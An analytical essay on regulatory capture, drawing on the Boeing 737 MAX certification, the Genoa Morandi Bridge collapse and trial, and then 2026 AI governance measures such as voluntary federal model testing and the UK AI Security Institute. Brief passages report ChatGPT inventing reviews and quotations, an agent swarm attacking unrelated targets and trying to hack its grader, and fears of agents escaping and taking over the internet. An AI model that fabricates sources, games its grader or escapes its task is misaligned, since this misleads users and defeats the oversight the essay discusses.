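Little takes the idea of quiet politics from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Culpepper argues that when voters are not following a subject, managers usually get their way without a public fight. Managers have expertise that legislators defer to, they influence how journalists and officials understand the problem, and they sit on the committees that draft the rules.

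According to the Times account that Little follows, lawmakers and lobbyists working on the 2018 FAA Reauthorization Act took guidance from a report on regulation that Boeing had written. Boeing and two trade associations also approached members of Congress in person. They helped persuade Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, where Boeing builds many of its aircraft, to introduce wording that required the FAA to give up control of many parts of certification. The final act required the FAA to hand over most of this work at the start of a project and allowed it to take the work back only after an investigation or inspection justified it. The act also created an industry-centred group to review the agency's performance and make recommendations about its employees' pay. Doug Anderson, a former FAA lawyer, told the Times that the act "mandated regulatory capture".

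The act cannot explain why the FAA approved the MAX, because it became law in October 2018, 19 months after the certification and just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash. Little notes that the FAA had certified the aircraft under the old rules, yet he calls the reporting a "smoking gun" for capture. The reporting is good evidence of Boeing's influence over Congress, but only indirect evidence about what FAA officials did between 2012 and 2017. An agency that delegates because a statute requires it to is also obeying the law. The House committee whose staff in 2020 blamed the FAA's capture had worked on the 2018 act, which passed with large majorities from both parties.

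Little also points to the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it oversees. Marion Blakey ran the FAA and then, from 2007, the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' main lobby group. Ali Bahrami left the FAA for a trade group and later returned as the FAA's head of aviation safety. Stephen Dickson was an executive at Delta Air Lines before he became FAA administrator in 2019. Little finds it hard to imagine such people judging neutrally. His doubt seems fair about Bahrami, whose career depended on manufacturers, but less so about Dickson. Airlines buy aircraft and have their own reasons to want safe ones, and Dickson told FAA staff to resist pressure to return the MAX to service quickly.

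### Reform and partial reversal

If Culpepper is right, business should lose much of its advantage once the public is paying attention, as it did after the second crash. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer chose to act on the agency's behalf, and to assign its own specialists to advise them. Manufacturers had to disclose any system that could move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA could not delegate its findings on critical systems until it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. The act also set penalties for supervisors who interfered with authorised representatives.

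Congress relaxed one provision two years later. The act had barred the FAA from certifying aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying the last two MAX models by then, so Congress exempted them in a large spending bill, in return for some safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 over Oregon because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. Its administrator, Mike Whitaker, told senators that June that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The blowout came from a manufacturing fault, which the 2020 act's rules on design would not have caught.

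In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Later that month the agency let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. The 2020 act was meant to stop the kind of pressure alleged here, and the proposed fine was far less than the price of one aircraft. But the FAA had found out about it, and under the new arrangement its own inspectors still did half the work.

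The inspector general's office lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as still open. One is for the FAA to update the rule on adding new technology to an existing design. That rule matters because Boeing certified the MAX as the twelfth derivative of a 1967 aircraft.

### The bridge in Genoa

On 14 August 2018 a 200-metre section of the Morandi Bridge in Genoa fell during a rainstorm, killing 43 people. Autostrade per l'Italia, a private company, ran the motorway under a state concession. Spea Engineering, which had inspected the bridge for decades, belonged to Autostrade's parent company, Atlantia. Little adds in Understanding Society's *The Morandi Bridge collapse and regulatory capture* that Autostrade was Spea's largest customer and that Spea had offices inside Autostrade's. His account relies mainly on a New York Times story of March 2019. A former Spea engineer called Autostrade's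 control over Spea "absolute".

The transport ministry was supposed to supervise them, but it was short of money and had a small fraction of Autostrade's staff. Little calls this a textbook case of regulatory capture. He adds that the Benetton family, Atlantia's main shareholder, threatened to sue an economist on a government advisory panel who had criticised the relationship. The state had a financial interest too, since Autostrade paid it nearly €600 million a year in taxes and fees.

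A criminal court in Genoa has since examined part of this account, and on 16 July 2026 it convicted 32 of 57 defendants, according to Barry and Hendrie's Associated Press report, *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted* (2026). Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, received 12 years, its former head of maintenance 11, and Spea's former chief executive five and a half. Mauro Coletta, who had headed the ministry's oversight of motorway concessions, received five, according to Sky TG24's *Crollo Ponte Morandi, 8 anni fa la tragedia*. Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026) reports 24 acquittals on the charges connected with the collapse. Castellucci's lawyers plan to appeal, saying that he relied on leading engineers and has become a scapegoat.

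In a summary of its findings, the court called the collapse "foreseeable and preventable". It found that some people at Autostrade and Spea had not monitored the bridge properly, and that some ministry officials had not properly supervised Autostrade's safety checks. The defendants blamed a construction defect. Raffaele Caruso, a lawyer in the case, answered that people had known about the defect since 1993, when engineers began repairing the cables on two of the bridge's three pylons. Nobody seriously checked whether the third pylon, which collapsed, had the same problem.

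Gianni Mion, a former head of the Benettons' holding company, told the court in 2023 that he had asked at a 2010 meeting whether anyone outside the company certified that the bridge was safe. He said an Autostrade executive replied that the company certified it itself.

The trial therefore supports Little's description of the inspections, but it is weaker evidence for his claim of capture. South China Morning Post's *Ex-Italian highway chief jailed for 12 years over Genoa bridge disaster* (2026) lists the charges as manslaughter, endangering transport safety and falsifying official documents, and a prosecutor can prove all three without showing that Autostrade influenced the ministry. Private profit also does not easily explain why Autostrade left the third pylon unrepaired from 1993, because the Italian state controlled the company until 1999.

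### Capture, scarcity or bad management

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that people blame capture for disasters too readily. Regulators reduce risks without eliminating them, so an accident can happen under a sensible rule that officials enforce honestly. A warning also looks much clearer in hindsight than it did at the time, among many others. A decision that pleases industry may still be right, as when an agency approves a safe aircraft. To establish capture, an investigator has to work out what an independent agency would have decided and show that industry influence explains the difference.

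The investigator also has to rule out a lack of capacity. Bad management is another possibility, since an agency can have enough people and expertise and still fail to get information to the person who needs it. Even a regulator with none of these faults can fail if the firm conceals information from it.

The evidence on MCAS points mainly to ignorance at the FAA. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, and nobody sent the agency an assessment of the stronger software. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA communicated poorly and had weak guidance on new technology in old models. Those are management failures. Officials who never learned how powerful MCAS had become could not have ignored the danger to please Boeing.

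Capture could still explain why the FAA let itself know so little. The inspector general's timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) records that Boeing, the FAA and the auditors were all finding problems with the delegation programme during the work on the MAX. FAA leaders had reason to worry about the programme but kept using it. To tell whether they did so for Boeing's sake, an investigator could compare how the FAA supervised Boeing with how it supervised small manufacturers that have no lobbyists. If it supervised them just as loosely, scarce resources or bad management would be the better explanation.

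Other decisions look more like capture, because the FAA had the knowledge and disregarded it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine fragments and another about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. None of these decisions caused the two crashes, so the strongest evidence of capture comes from the decisions with the least serious consequences.

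The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash is harder to classify. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. They assumed some 4,800 aircraft and about 45 years of service, which comes to 15 ÷ (4,800 × 45), or roughly 0.00007 crashes per aircraft per year. Only about 350 were flying at the time, so at that rate the chance of a crash in the next six months was around 1%. An honest official might have accepted that risk while Boeing corrected the software. But the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope with a failure, and the second crash came within three months. The bad assumption could reflect deference to Boeing or poor analysis. Emails and drafts from the people who chose the figure would help show which it was.

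ANAS, Italy's state road company, had no powerful private owner like the Benetton family, but a viaduct it managed at Fossano fell in 2017 and its bridge at Albiano Magra fell in 2020. This suggests that Italy's trouble with inspections went well beyond one powerful concession holder. The ministry may still have been captured, since an agency can be too weak to supervise anyone and also especially reluctant to challenge Autostrade. In early 2018 a ministry committee reviewed Autostrade's plan to strengthen the bridge's cables, including documents that estimated the loss of steel at 10 to 20%. Traffic continued as before. This would be capture if the committee's members understood the figure and kept quiet for Autostrade's sake, or incapacity if they could not tell what it meant.

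Regulators should not simply keep their distance from industry. The public administration scholars Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood point out that closeness also gives regulators knowledge they need. The FAA seems to have been close to Boeing in the wrong way. Its managers dealt readily with the company's executives, while the engineers who reviewed MCAS knew too little about it. The 2020 act responds sensibly by requiring FAA specialists to advise Boeing's representatives directly, which gives an employee with a concern someone to tell outside the company.

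Little's account can accommodate all these explanations. In his post on delegation, he lists expertise, funding and industry's power to resist as obstacles that would remain even if anti-regulation ideology ended. This breadth makes his theory hard to refute, and the theory cannot show how much each cause contributed. It is more useful as a guide to investigation, because it directs attention to particular people, what they knew and what they stood to lose. At Boeing these include the representative whose concerns reached only colleagues, and in Genoa they include named people at the operator, the inspection firm and the ministry. Little treated the bridge collapse as a failure of the whole system, while Caruso stressed "individualized" responsibilities, and an actor-centred view allows both to be right. The judges' written reasons are the most likely place to learn what the convicted ministry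 officials knew. Engineering News-Record's *Italian Court Convicts 32 in Morandi Bridge Collapse Case* says they were due within 90 days unless the court extended the deadline.

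## Applying the argument to artificial intelligence

In March 2023 Little asked ChatGPT whether anyone had reviewed *A New Social Ontology of Government*. It described three nonexistent reviews, attributing them to real journals and plausible reviewers. It also gave him five invented quotations from his 2022 book *Confronting Evil in History*, including one cited to page 97, though the book has only 68 pages. In *ChatGPT makes stuff up*, which does not discuss regulation, Little (2023) concluded that the program only strings together words that tend to occur together, and called it "unreliable all the way down".

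This was a fair warning about the ChatGPT of early 2023, which could not look anything up. Current chatbots can search the web, and they invent references much less often, though they still make mistakes. Little's view that such programs cannot solve problems is out of date. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models struggled to write even one sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the biggest AI companies.

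Little does not seem to have applied his theory of government to AI, so what follows is inference from his book and posts, and he might not agree with it.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up a system for testing advanced models: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It works roughly like this:

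1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

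Developers take part voluntarily. The order gives no agency the power to block a release, and it bars reading the testing section as authorizing a compulsory licence or permit. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) places the test period before a model's public release, but the order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come earlier.

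An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US medicines regulator, but the draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Washington Times (2026) names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents. Companies reportedly feared that 90 days would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests.

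The test period shrank by two-thirds after people with a stake in it telephoned the president. This is fairly weak evidence of capture, although it looks a lot like Boeing's influence on the 2018 aviation act. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, so the industry was not united, and the worry about allied testing was partly about safety. The lobbying also cannot have removed a government power to stop dangerous models, because the draft never contained one.

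The system itself is hard to judge because the White House kept it secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had finished it by 3 August without disclosing the document, the test metrics or a start date. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the system covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. That could be right even though the order forbids licensing, since a company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of participants.

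### Testing the model and examining the company

Nearly all the knowledge about MCAS was inside Boeing, but knowledge about AI is more evenly divided. A developer knows how it trained its model, while the NSA knows things about attacks on computers that companies do not. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for public testing on the grounds that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The June order therefore uses the government where it has the most to contribute.

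The government still depends on the developer to come forward. The order does not require a second test if the developer retrains the model after the first, so the government could be left with an assessment of a weaker system, as the FAA was with MCAS.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves most other checking to the companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Outside evaluators can help, but Spea, which inspected the Morandi Bridge, was also a separate company from Autostrade. An evaluator whom the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss has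 the same principal-agent problem that Spea had. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. This board might help if the evaluators report to it.

Little would also find agencies with conflicting goals here, as in his example of the Commerce Department. The order opens by rejecting burdensome regulation that would "stifle" innovation, then calls for security officials to examine the industry's most valuable products before launch. An official whose test is running late will have to decide which goal matters more. The NSA also has conflicting goals, because it both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws helps the agency break into foreign systems but also endangers the ones it protects. The order does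 reduce the risk of deadlock between loosely coupled agencies by letting one official decide which models it covers. However, that official is the head of the NSA, whose own goals conflict.

Its largest gap is management. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Testing a finished model would not reveal that executives had ignored such warnings. Timing may also be a problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the incident that most alarmed Amodei, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The presence of a grader suggests that this happened during training or testing, in which case a check shortly before release could have come too late.

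Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. This proposal is much closer to what Little wanted from the NRC than the June order is.

The NRC's experience suggests keeping the evaluators' job narrow. Its researchers could not show that better-managed plants had fewer accidents, and nobody has shown such a link for AI companies. But an evaluator can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether an engineer's warning reached someone who could act on it, without a general measure of good management. The engineer could also take the warning straight to the evaluator.

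### A public body with its own testers

Britain has gone further in building its own expertise. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff as of mid-2026. It has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release. It studies cyberattacks, whether safeguards prevent misuse, whether models behave as their developers intend, and whether a model could copy itself or evade control.

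Many of the institute's leaders come from the industry. Its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Little's suspicion of the revolving door applies here, but hardly anyone outside these companies has experience building such models. A rule against hiring from these companies would probably leave the institute as ignorant as the FAA reviewers who did not understand MCAS.

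MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a UK institute's warning that tests run with small computing budgets can underestimate what a model can do. Good testing is therefore expensive, since a model that fails to break into a system with a small budget may succeed with a larger one.

Rare faults also take many tests to find. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 independent tasks has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of seeing it at least once. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tasks. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

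The institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on companies' goodwill and has a reason not to annoy them. The NRC had almost the reverse problem with plant management, since it had the authority but no good measure. Giving the institute a right of access would be a small step and would remove the most obvious source of pressure. A power to block releases would be a much bigger step, because the institute would have to defend a threshold in court, and there is no agreed threshold yet.

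### Restraint without a law

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

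That is evidence for self-regulation, because a company accepted a commercial cost that no law required, and the delay was longer than the 30 days in the June order. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes how one company's good practice can spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is the kind of actor-centred explanation Little likes, because it depends on what particular recruits say to particular managers. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection.

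The same facts also show that outsiders have little reason to count on companies' restraint. Anthropic set the standard and judged whether it had met it, and a later chief executive could drop the policy. OpenAI's executives, in the same industry and under similar competition, reportedly ignored their own staff's warnings. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, but two of its aircraft still crashed. Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, and he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself.

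Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead on safety also has to stay near the front of the race, which encourages its rivals to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". A leading company may also prefer rules that resemble what it already does, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. However, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and says that obeying a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. This counts in his favour, because a company seeking lenient rules for itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

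### Where reactors and aircraft stop being good guides

An engineer can list the events that a reactor must survive, though the list is sometimes too short, as it was at Fukushima. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, because the same model may draft a contract or look for flaws in a bank's software, and its developer learns about many uses only after customers have tried them.

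AI also changes too quickly to build up a long safety record. A new model may replace the old one within months and behave differently, so years of safe use of earlier models are weaker evidence that the next one is safe. Even with decades of reactor records, Rose and Sweeting could not estimate the rate of core melts to within a factor of nine. Regulators get plenty of data on common AI faults because so many people use the models every day, but they lack such data on rare disasters.

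Copying AI models creates problems that have no real equivalent in aviation. The FAA could ground the MAX 9, but if a thief copies a model's weights, or a company publishes them, no regulator can take the copies out of use. Copies also make poor backups for each other. Suppose a model misses a dangerous flaw in one case out of 100. An independent checker with the same error rate would reduce the misses to one in 10,000, but a second copy of the same model may miss exactly the same cases, leaving the rate close to one in 100. The backup pumps maintained by the same badly supervised crew had a milder form of this problem.

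Many of the dangers of AI also come from deliberate misuse. Most reactor and aircraft regulation tries to prevent accidents, but an AI regulator also has to worry about criminals who look for weaknesses the tests did not cover.

Investigators could judge Boeing's simulator test against the four-second guideline for pilots' reactions, but AI has few agreed standards of this kind. When the British government founded its institute, it noted that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, suggests ways to strengthen the June order and calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

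These differences weaken the case for copying a licensing system much more than they weaken Little's account of organisations. AI companies still have managers under pressure to launch and engineers whose warnings may not be acted on.

### Resilience instead of licences

Someone could accept all of Little's account of weak government and conclude that government should not license AI at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best argument for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

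They argue that neither a tester nor the model itself can determine whether a marketer or a fraudster will send a persuasive email, so the best defences against fraud are email filters and alert recipients. Similarly, the best protection against AI that finds software flaws may be to use AI to fix those flaws first. Licensing also stops working once somebody steals a powerful model or a developer abroad publishes one. And it favours large companies that can afford the process, which leaves fewer firms with more influence over their regulator.

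Little's theory strengthens this argument. If agencies are "myopic and unsteady", it seems unwise to make public safety depend on one agency's correct judgement about a technology that its own developers don't fully understand. Resilience spreads the work among many organisations, so that one can fail without the others failing. Weick's more favourable view of loose coupling applies here. Narayanan and Kapoor still want government to act, and they support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

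The main reply is that resilience also needs state capacity, and perhaps more of it. The June order directs agencies to help defend rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and to coordinate the repair of software flaws with industry. This work involves thousands of organisations, many without a security specialist, whereas only a handful of companies train the most powerful models. A weak government might find it easier to monitor those companies than to protect every hospital. The order also makes the work subject to available funds.

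Early testing can also provide time to build resilience. If officials learn before release that a model can break into a common type of software, the people who maintain that software can start fixing it before criminals have the model. The order's trusted partners could serve this purpose. This is a good argument for early access but a weaker one for licences, since the government could share the warning without the power to stop the release.

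The case for resilience is weakest for accidents inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast that businesses will adopt AI slowly, and rapid progress in the models does not refute that. But a swarm of agents that escapes its task could cause harm without any business adopting it. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that he worried such a swarm could, within 6 to 12 months, be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast deserves some caution because he is promoting a policy. Even a much smaller risk than he describes would justify putting inspectors where the agents run, because better email filters and patched hospital software would only limit the damage after the swarm had escaped.
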